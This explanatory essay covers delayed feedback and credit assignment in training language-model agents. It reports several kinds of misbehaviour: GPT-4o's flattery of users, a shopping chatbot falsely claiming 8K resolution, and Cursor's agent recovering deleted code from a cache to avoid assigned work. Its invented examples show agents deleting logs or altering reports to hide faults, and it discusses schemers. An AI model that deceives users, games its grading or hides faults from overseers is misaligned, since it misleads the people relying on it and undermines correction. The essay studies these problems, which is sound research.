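A user who reacts quickly may not yet know whether the answer was any good. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

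OpenAI first explained the mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

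In an invented example, someone asks a model for its opinion on a doubtful business plan, and the model can either point out the problems or praise the plan. The model's total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and the reward from users' feedback buttons.

| Reply | Main reward | Reward from buttons | Total if buttons count for 20% | Total if buttons count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
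| Points out the problems | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Praise gets a higher reward than criticism once users' button presses make up more than 40 per cent of the total. Below that, the presses shrink criticism's lead, but criticism still gets the higher reward. A developer who tested several modest changes one at a time might therefore see nothing wrong until the changes were combined.

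Credit assignment is easy when a model is trained on users' reactions. A thumbs-up comes soon after a reply and concerns only that reply, so the feedback is hardly delayed or sparse. But a user can react before finding out whether the reply was right, as when someone is told that their plan is brilliant and gives a thumbs-up before trying to carry it out.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI measures such trials partly by the same buttons, along with people's preferences between answers and how much they use the product. A model trained to win immediate approval should do well on a test of it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results from users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and has since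 said it would add one.

### Judging after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of showing raters the consequences of a model's advice before they judge it. They call the method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A language model simulates the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting bad advice harm people would be unethical.

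In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot can see the full details of each product, but the customer has to ask about them. During training, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided whether to buy and then judged the chatbot's service. It gave ordinary feedback straight after the conversation, and hindsight feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each kind of advice they studied.

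A *true utility* score measured how much the advice had really helped. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, one who buys a product that fails the requirement scores −1, and one who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the customer paid $1,250 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

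The following results are for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained with PPO on immediate judgements got nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have done much better to buy nothing. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, their average score of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of them bought something that failed their requirement. In one conversation, this chatbot told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

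Immediate feedback did more harm with PPO than with DPO. Cundy and Gleave found a similar difference with weak lie detectors. The likely reason in both cases is that PPO, unlike DPO, has the model write new answers during training.

Hindsight works because the simulated outcome depends on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it. Liang and colleagues express this as two estimates of the same thing:

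value in foresight = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

value in hindsight = expected benefit, given what the simulator believes about the world

A chatbot can raise the value in foresight by changing the customer's beliefs. It can't raise the value in hindsight this way if the simulator is given only the customer's decision and not the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. With the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator, PPO training still produced a true utility of 0.12.

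The simulation must also run for long enough to include the consequences that matter. If later benefits are discounted by a factor γ per step, stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping the simulation after ten steps can distort the comparison by up to 3.1, out of a largest possible difference of 10. Stopping after fifty steps lowers the maximum distortion to less than 0.05. Both figures assume that the simulation is accurate for the steps it covers.

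Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it.

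| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, the first ratings also did not correlate significantly with true utility.

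The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, with invented requirements and answers that the chatbots had written in advance. People who bought nothing got no new information before the second rating, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable purchase, that rating would probably not have revealed it.

The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

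Hindsight helped here even though Farquhar and colleagues warned that basing approval on results gives an agent a reason to influence those results. The shopping chatbot could influence them only through the customer's decision, since it could not change a television's resolution. An agent that could edit the product database might earn a good rating in hindsight by changing the record of what the customer had bought. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of advice in more complicated situations with several stages.

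### Revising a reward later

A simulation gives the rater some of the benefit of waiting, without the delay. Trainers could instead score an action immediately and revise the score when they learn more. This idea came up in the online discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which imagines a company training a powerful model on many kinds of tasks using human feedback.

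In that discussion, Cotra expected developers to revise rewards routinely, not only to punish bad behaviour. The model gets a best-guess reward straight away, so training does not slow down. If developers find out weeks or months later that the model's plan worked badly, they change the reward for the original action and train the model on it again. Cotra thought this would improve long-range planning, which is a strong commercial reason to do it.

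Stored episodes let the trainer return to the exact action and revise its reward. To remove all the effects of a mistaken reward, the trainer would have to go back to the weights from before the mistake and repeat all the training since. With live users, even this would not be enough, because their later reactions were to models that the mistaken reward had already influenced. Applying a correction to the current weights takes less computation, but the old episode is now stale data. At the rate Cursor updates its model, a correction after three weeks would reach a model about a hundred versions newer than the one that took the action.

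Cotra also pointed out a danger in revising rewards. If the score after all revisions is the one that counts, training favours whatever makes that score high, including influence over the revisions. In an invented example, an agent finishes a job that has a fault, and the overseer gives it 1 point at once but changes this to −1 if the fault comes to light within a month.

| What the agent does | Score at once | Chance that the overseer finds a fault | Average score after revision |
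|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fault | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Leaves the fault and deletes the log | 1 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Fixes the fault | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The immediate scores give the agent no reason to fix anything. Revising them makes fixing the fault the best choice, which is an improvement, but it also makes deleting the log much better than leaving it alone. If the agent left the log intact while trying to fix the fault, and its attempts worked less than 80 per cent of the time, it would earn more by deleting the log instead.

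One participant in the discussion added that revising scores later undermines the safety of training an AI system only on short tasks. A task might take ten minutes, but if its score can change a year later, events during that year can affect what training strengthens. Another participant doubted that this would matter to a model that had learned to care about something other than its reward, such as not hurting people. But whatever the model comes to want, deleting the log raises the revised score, so if the agent ever tries it, the update will make it more likely to do so again.

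### What a late judgement can be attached to

Waiting usually gives the overseer better information, but more possible causes accumulate in the meantime. Suppose a coding agent makes an edit, the customer keeps it, and the program crashes three weeks later. The crash is better evidence of the code's quality than the customer's first reaction, but by then the agent may have made forty edits. If the trainer divides a penalty of −1 equally among them, as TAMER would if every edit were equally likely to be the target, the faulty edit and the thirty-nine sound ones each get −0.025. TAMER could keep its errors small because a trainer's reaction time limited the possible targets to a few actions.

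Good records can again narrow the search for the action that caused a result. If a programmer traces the crash to one line and finds the edit that introduced it, the whole penalty can be assigned to that edit, however long ago it was made. Anthropic could likewise connect the false police tip to a single form after more than two months. A customer's gradual loss of trust in an assistant is much harder to trace because it may come from hundreds of replies that each seemed fine at the time.

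## Agents that take a hundred steps before they are graded

A coding agent's log usually records every command it ran, so someone who read it closely could often find the one that made the attempt fail. Training produces too many logs for people to read, so a program usually checks the finished work and gives the whole attempt one score.

An agent works in *turns*. In each turn, the model writes text, usually including a call to a tool such as a search engine, and then reads what the tool returns. Zhang reports that agents take from ten to more than a hundred turns per attempt and routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up using SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, nearly six times the length of DeepSeek-R1's average answer to a hard competition problem.

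The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

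The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

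Tasks that take people longer generally require more turns, though hours of human work don't convert directly into turns. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single final score becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. Researchers have mostly responded by trying to create a separate signal for each step.

### One bad call among sixty turns

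Suppose an online shop sometimes charges for delivery twice, and an agent has to fix the program. In each of four attempts, the agent reads the bug report at turn 1 and opens the pricing file at turn 2. The attempts then differ:

| Attempt | Turn 3 | What happens next | Score | GRPO advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for every place that adds the charge | Removes the duplicate and finishes at turn 40 | 1 | +1 |
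| 2 | Restores last month's version of the file | Takes 57 sound turns, but the old file lacks a new discount | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Restores last month's version of the file | Notices the missing discount at turn 30, undoes the change, fixes the bug and finishes at turn 60 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Searches for every place that adds the charge | Fixes the bug but breaks something else at turn 50 | 0 | −1 |

In attempt 2, the 57 sound turns get the same −1 as the bad call. In attempt 3, restoring the old file gets the same +1 as undoing the mistake. Each choice at turn 3 earns +1 once and −1 once, so this group provides no net evidence about which choice is better.

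More episodes would eventually reveal the difference, but the number needed rises quickly as each choice matters less. With the 100 episodes in the earlier example, a real effect of 20 percentage points was twice the typical difference due to luck. An effect of one point needs 40,000 episodes to reach the same ratio.

Zhang describes how agents that train on one score per long attempt can settle into repetitive behaviour, because the updates are too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. Other researchers have named this the "echo trap".

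### Comparing attempts at the same point

Attempts at one task begin in the same place, and agents often go round in circles, so some situations occur repeatedly in a group. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats to compare individual actions. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the agent took in the same situation. When the only reward comes at the end, it then calculates:

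return of an action = discount factor^(turns until the end) × final score

step advantage = (return − average return in that situation) ÷ standard deviation of those returns

total advantage = episode advantage + weight × step advantage

The situation after turn 2 is the same in all four attempts at the delivery bug. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two searches get step advantages of +1.19 and −0.99, and the two restorations get +0.79 and −0.99. Searching now has a slightly higher average advantage, but only because discounting gives the shorter of the two successes a higher return. Restoring the old file in attempt 3 still gets a positive step advantage, although the agent succeeded in spite of it.

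GiGPO outperformed GRPO on two common benchmarks with a Qwen model of seven billion weights. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, success rose from 77.6 per cent with GRPO to 90.8 per cent with GiGPO. In WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product, success rose from 66.1 to 75.2 per cent. GiGPO's comparisons reuse attempts already collected for training, so they add almost no time.

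The method works less well when situations seldom repeat. Once the four attempts start editing the program in different ways, their files may never match again, so most of the 57 sound turns in attempt 2 would have nothing to be compared with. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested GiGPO on research tasks that require searching the web. It scored 13.3 per cent on GAIA, a set of real-world questions, while GRPO scored 34.3 per cent. In another test, a smaller model trained with GiGPO took fewer turns than the one trained with GRPO and never opened a document that contained the answer. One guess is that the discount contributed by giving more credit to quick successes. Yin and colleagues were also testing GiGPO as a rival to their own method.

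Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get more out of repeated situations by combining all the attempts into one map. Each distinct situation is a point on the map, and each action is an arrow to the next point. Starting from 1 for success and 0 for failure, GraphHCA works backwards to estimate the chance of success at every point:

chance at a point = discount factor × average chance at the next points, weighted by how often attempts went there

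credit for a step = log(chance after the step) − log(chance before it)

The method compares this credit with the credit of other steps from the same point, then adds the result to the episode's advantage. The discount penalizes going in circles, since a map with merged points would not otherwise reflect how long each attempt took.

Suppose eight attempts reach turn 3 of the delivery task. In four of them the agent searches, and three of these succeed. In the other four it restores the old file, and one succeeds. Ignoring the discount, the chance of success is 0.5 before turn 3, 0.75 after a search and 0.25 after a restoration. A search therefore gets a credit of +0.41, and a restoration gets −0.69. The one search that ended in failure gets the same +0.41 as the other searches, and the restoration that led to a lucky success still gets −0.69. This method therefore corrects both errors that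 GRPO made at turn 3.

On ALFWorld, GraphHCA raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO and up to 4.7 points over the best other step-level method in the comparison.

Both methods can give credit to the wrong action when two different situations look the same. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that grouping steps by what the agent currently observes can combine steps with different histories. For example, two agents might have the same file open, but one has already deleted a failing test. Almost anything that agent does next is more likely to end in success, so a pointless edit to the file could get credit that belongs to the deletion.

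GraphHCA's formula also assumes that an action always has the same result. Real tools are less predictable, and the logarithm in the formula then tilts the step credit towards safer actions. Suppose a risky action is equally likely to lead to a point with a 90 per cent chance of success or one with a 10 per cent chance, while a safe action always leads to a 35 per cent chance. The risky action succeeds more often, 50 per cent of the time, but the average logarithm of its chance of success is −1.20, compared with −1.05 for the safe action. The step credit would favour the safe action, and only the episode's own score would favour the risky one. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding.

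Step credit works better when combined with episode credit than when used alone. The *Granularity-Adaptive* paper trained a small model on ALFWorld with different mixtures of the two. Success was 85.9 per cent with episode credit alone, 84.6 per cent with step credit alone and 93.1 per cent with equal parts of each. It rose to 96.9 per cent when step credit was given more weight on steps with more surprising text, as measured by the model's own probabilities. Shuffling those weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5 per cent, so it mattered which steps got the extra weight. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from at most one training run per setting and from the checkpoint that did best in evaluation.

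### How likely an action looks in hindsight

In the eight attempts at the delivery task, the agent searched half the time overall but three quarters of the time when it succeeded. The ratio between these is 1.5:

hindsight ratio = probability of the action, given that the attempt succeeded ÷ probability of the action beforehand

By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it, which is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the action made success more likely. GraphHCA's credit is the logarithm of this ratio.

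Counting works only when attempts pass through the same situation. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead ask the language model to estimate the ratio. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures how probable each of its earlier actions looks with that knowledge. Leaving out a setting that sharpens the probabilities, it calculates:

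hindsight score = geometric mean of the probabilities of the action's tokens, given the outcome

estimated ratio = hindsight score ÷ average hindsight score in the attempt

HCAPO limits this ratio to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted final score. It then compares the result with the rest of the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it ignores negative hindsight signals, so a useful action that looks odd in hindsight keeps the credit GRPO gave it.

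With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop. Spreading some credit to neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld success rate to 96.9 per cent.

The estimated ratio differs from the true one in a way that could favour routine actions. Suppose a successful attempt has four routine actions and one inspired action. The model assigns each routine action a probability of 0.95 whether or not it is given the outcome, but its probability for the inspired action rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when it is told that the attempt succeeded.

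| Action | True ratio | HCAPO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| Inspired | 4.0 | 0.48 |

The estimates reverse the order because HCAPO divides by the attempt's average score, 0.84, instead of each action's own earlier probability. This would strengthen predictable actions more than the rare ones that changed the outcome. The probabilities in this example are invented, however, and HCAPO's good results suggest that the problem does not stop the method from working on these benchmarks.

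An action can also look important in hindsight because successful attempts at such tasks usually include it. After a model's program passes, running the full set of tests may look like an obvious part of that success, even if the tests revealed nothing and the fix came from rereading the bug report.

Other work confirms that hindsight methods depend heavily on the quality of the estimate. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, note that the correct hindsight probabilities change whenever the policy does, so a model that predicts them must keep learning from new data. Even with perfect hindsight, an older method learned slowly in one of their simulations, where only the first of 50 actions mattered and random rewards followed every action except the last. It learned slowly because it still credited each action with the random reward that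 came immediately after it. Ramesh and colleagues also found that an ordinary critic remains the better choice when informative feedback soon follows an action.

### Turns that the model cites

Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so many agents summarise their work and continue from the summary. Yin and colleagues (October 2026) use these summaries to assign credit. In their method, Self-Credit, the model cites by number the earlier turns that supplied important evidence, both in every summary and at the end of the attempt.

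A model could defeat the purpose by citing everything. Self-Credit therefore checks each citation against the other attempts at the same question, treating two searches as similar if they found many of the same documents. It then multiplies the episode's advantage by a weight:

advantage of a turn = episode advantage × weight of the turn

The rules for the weights are real, but the numbers in this table are invented:

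| Outcome of the attempt | Other attempts that cite a similar turn | Weight of the cited turn |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one other success and no failures | 2 |
| Success | At least one failure | 1 |
| Success | None | 1.5 |
| Failure | At least one other failure and no successes | 2 |
| Failure | Any other case | 1 |

Turns the model does not cite have a weight of 1. In a successful attempt, the summaries and the final answer automatically count as cited.

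Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights answered 47.0 per cent correctly after training with Self-Credit, 41.4 per cent with the best rival method and 33.3 per cent with GRPO. The test had only 83 questions, so the lead over the best rival is about five questions, though the figures are averages over three runs.

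The model's choice of turns mattered. Accuracy was 38.6 per cent when Self-Credit used random turns instead of the cited ones, and 42.2 per cent when it applied the weights to all turns. But the citations were far from perfect. Yin and colleagues had a stronger model pick out the important turns, then scored the citations on including these turns and leaving out the others. The trained model scored 71.7 out of 100, while citing every turn would have scored 60.1.

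Self-Credit can make a useless turn more likely on average, which the basic policy-gradient update does not do. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the model always cites a certain kind of turn that has no effect on the outcome. If no other attempt cites a similar turn, the cited turn gets +1.5 in a success and −1 in a failure, an average of +0.25. A useless turn that the model doesn't cite gets +1 and −1, which average to zero. Training would therefore make the model take more turns of the kind it cites.

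One experiment fits this arithmetic. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for turns cited only by failed attempts, an eight-billion-parameter model searched excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer. They think the extra credit for cited turns probably caused this. The model's accuracy fell from 40.6 to 26.5 per cent.

### A hint at the faulty turn

Sometimes the trainer already knows which turn was wrong. In Cursor's example, a coding agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the message "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The error hardly affects the final score, so training on that score does little to prevent it.

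For Composer 2.5, the successor to the coding agent that Cursor also trains on live users, Cursor corrects such errors directly. It inserts a short hint just before the faulty message, such as a reminder with a list of the available tools. The model then recalculates the probabilities of what it might write there. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint:

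total loss = loss from the final score + KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the hint

The divergence covers only the faulty turn, and training reduces the total loss. In a hypothetical case, the model might give a tool that doesn't exist a probability of 60 per cent and a suitable real tool 30 per cent. With the hint, these might change to 2 and 90 per cent. A low score for the turn would only discourage the wrong tool, whereas the hint also shifts probability to the right one.

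Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as for tool errors. It says Composer 2.5 is substantially better than Composer 2 at long tasks. But the new model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and Cursor does not report how much the hints contributed.

The method depends on finding the faulty turn and writing a good hint for it. That is easy when a tool returns an error message, but much harder when an agent chooses a poor design that causes trouble fifty turns later. If the hint is wrong, the loss term based on it pushes the model towards the wrong action whether or not the attempt succeeded.

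A good hint could also have side effects, although Cursor does not report testing for them. With the reminder in its context, the model might become more likely to write "according to the list above", and training would then encourage it to mention a list that isn't there. The same weights produce every other turn, so training on a hint to explain something more briefly could make the model leave out warnings in other turns. Drori and colleagues found this kind of spillover between a model's output and its reasoning.

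### When the record is enough to assign credit

All these methods estimate how much an action mattered, and Zhang explains when such an estimate can be correct. The most reliable approach is to restore the exact situation before the action, try both the action and an alternative, and let the agent finish the task each time. If everything after the action follows the same rules in both cases, the average difference in final score is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

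For example, the trainer could save the state of the computer before turn 3 of the delivery task and run 50 continuations after each choice. If 20 per cent succeed after restoring the old file and 60 per cent after searching, the restoration's credit relative to the search is −0.4. The credit depends on the alternative, so restoring the file might look good compared with deleting it.

Such tests take a lot of compute. Testing all 64 turns of an average SWE-bench attempt this way would require 6,400 continuations, each about half an attempt long. Assigning credit in that one attempt would use roughly 420 million tokens.

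Restoring the exact situation can also be difficult. Feeding the same text back into a model does not always reproduce its internal state exactly, and it does not restore a web page that has changed since. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to measure how much the results vary on their own.

Without restoration, the record may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which the following story makes more concrete. An agent sees either a red or a blue notice, with equal probability, but the log leaves the notice out. The agent uses tool A when the notice is red and tool B when it is blue, and it always succeeds. What the log cannot show is whether the other tool would have worked:

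| Notice | Tool the agent uses | Would the other tool work in world 1? | Would the other tool work in world 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | No | Yes |
| Blue | B | Yes | No |

In world 1, tool A would always work and tool B would work half the time, so using A instead of B raises the average score by one half. In world 2, these success rates are reversed, so using A instead of B lowers the average score by one half. The logs from the two worlds are identical, so collecting more of them would not help tell the worlds apart.

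A trainer can still learn from logs under two stronger assumptions: the logs record everything that influences both the agent's choice and its success, and the agent sometimes makes each available choice in the same situation. GiGPO and GraphHCA need similar assumptions when they compare attempts at the same point. HCAPO and Self-Credit rely on the model's evaluations of its own actions. Zhang would treat these evaluations as predictions until someone checks them against restored situations. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 10 explicitly address information missing from the record and 19 the difficulty of replaying events.

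### Success rates and unwanted behaviour

Papers on these methods mostly measure how often the agent completes its task. That is a reasonable test of whether better credit helps an agent learn, but it is little evidence of what else the agent learned. Yin and colleagues are a partial exception, since they also counted turns, checked which documents the agents opened and reported the excessive searching.

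Cursor reports a more serious kind of unwanted behaviour in Composer 2.5. In some training tasks, the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program, and tests checked the result. As the agent became more capable, it found ways to avoid this work. In one case, it found a leftover cache, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents but does not say how common they were.

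More accurate credit would make such a workaround easier to learn. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts at a task succeed, but 90 per cent succeed when the agent opens the cache. The hindsight ratio for opening the cache is then 3, a correct estimate that would lead GraphHCA to single out that step and strengthen it. Self-Credit might do the same if the model cited the cache as important evidence. To avoid reinforcing such steps, Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to keep later results out of each step's reward. Hints could discourage the agent from opening the cache, but only after someone had noticed the workaround.

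Scoring individual steps during evaluation might reveal more than the final success rate, but *The Horizon Gap* warns that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a trainer gives extra credit to steps that a model rates as important, and then uses a similar model to judge whether the trained agent takes important steps, the agent could score well by taking steps that only look important.

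## Which motives late judgement favours

A coding agent that fixes a customer's bug might be responding to the customer's request, or it might have worked out which tests a grader will run. If both kinds of reasoning lead to the same program, they earn the same score, and crediting each action more accurately will not distinguish them. They can still lead to different behaviour later, for example when nobody tests the agent's work.

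Researchers say a model has a *motive* to seek something if it tends to choose actions that it expects to bring that thing about. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. If a model can reason about its own grading, late judgement may affect which motives training strengthens, as well as which actions. Researchers have argued about this effect far more than they have measured it.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

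Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained on reward does not necessarily come to want reward, because reward just strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone goes out for pizza, thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends. If the pizza is rewarding, the brain makes those thoughts more likely to guide similar decisions in future. Neither thought is about reward, so strengthening them does not create a desire for reward. But a person who went out thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might gradually come to care more about reward itself.

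Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations the robot uses to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

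Turner argues, in response to the objection that training selects for high reward, that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Turner expected trained agents to have some desire for reward, but not as their main motive. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly and do not build in planning.

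Critics replied that in practice reward does not always match the intended task. Suppose the tests are wrong in 5 per cent of programming tasks. A model that always writes the correct program fails those tasks, while a model that works out what the tests check can pass every task. The second model scores higher, which is a good reason to expect training to favour it. Turner answered that a higher score has no effect unless the model tries the behaviour that earns it during training. A model that understood its training might avoid trying things that would change its aims.

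Another objection is that a training method without any planning can still produce a system that plans. Suppose researchers train a small network to choose between two levers, only one of which pays out at a time. If the network receives no input, it learns to choose the left lever when that one pays out, and keeps choosing it after the payout moves to the right one. But if it receives a record of its past choices and payouts, and the payout moves often during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures, even when its weights no longer change. The training method contains no model of the levers, but the network it produces can track which one pays out. A language model is only partly like this network, because it usually doesn't see its training score and has to infer it from test results, instructions and similar clues.

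Language models also differ from the robot because they learn about reinforcement learning from text before they undergo it. They can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, and a good score can strengthen those thoughts. Turner noted in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that this prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce a model that prefers reward itself to finishing the task.

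Much of this dispute is about how often a model thinks about reward during training and how much its score improves when it does.

### How a motive gains influence

The *behavioural selection model* is a way to compare motives. It treats an AI model's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces lead to its own selection. To predict which patterns will last, researchers trace the effects of those actions on the score, the weights and the developer's decision to release the AI model.

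Training can strengthen a motive that doesn't aim at reward. For example, a model whose motive is to get a high number in the training log may do its tasks well, because that raises both the number and the reward used in the update. If the model finds a way to edit the log, it can satisfy the same motive without earning any reward, and training will stop strengthening that motive. Whether a motive lasts therefore depends partly on what the model can do.

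Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this approach to identify motives that can do about as well as possible in training. A *fitness-seeker* aims at its own influence on future behaviour, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward. A *schemer* seeks influence to achieve some long-term goal. A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when coding and pleasing users in conversation, can do equally well if it covers every situation in training.

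All of these motives can produce the same behaviour, so the score can't determine which one the model learns. That depends heavily on what the model was like beforehand and what it happens to try. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer process, in which the strategies a model tries early can determine what it finally learns.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking should win over habits suited to particular tasks. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it does not:

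expected reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward. Each skill is the average score the model gets when it uses that approach. The policy-gradient update then changes the log-odds of p, which is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), by an average amount proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (reward-seeking skill − local skill)

Suppose reasoning about reward raises the average score by 0.2 but occurs in only one attempt in a thousand. The formula gives about 0.0002. If it occurred in half of attempts, the formula would give 0.05, 250 times as much. The model practises its local skill in the other 999 attempts, so the advantage of 0.2 may disappear before reward-seeking becomes common.

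Training on many kinds of task can change the result. Working out what the grader rewards could help with both formatting spreadsheets and proving theorems, while a spreadsheet trick doesn't help with theorems. If reward-seeking transfers between tasks like this, every kind of task strengthens it, while the model has to learn local skills separately for each. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task training must include for it to prevail over local skills. In the simulations, this relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

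The equations behind these results do not include delay, and the results depend on the assumptions made. The main simulations assume that reward-seeking gives better scores at first, and that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a model that is also thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that the second assumption is probably unrealistic, and proposes experiments with language models to test the theory.

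### Four motives under early and late judgement

The behavioural selection model can show what delay might change. For example, an agent might plan a grocer's orders for the coming month. The manager could score the plan the same day or wait for the monthly report on waste and empty shelves.

| What the agent does | Score on the day | Score after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a sound but plain plan | 0.7 | 0.8 |
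| Writes an impressive plan that orders too much | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Writes the impressive plan and keeps spoiled food out of the report | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best choice depends on the agent's motive and on when the manager gives the score:

| Motive | Judged on the day | Judged after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | Sound plan, 0.7 | Sound plan, 0.8 |
| Looking good at the moment of grading | Impressive plan, 0.9 | Altered report, 0.9 |
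| Getting reward on the episode | Impressive plan, 0.9 | Altered report, 0.9 |
| Having influence beyond the episode | Impressive plan, 0.9 | Altered report, 0.9, if discovery is unlikely |

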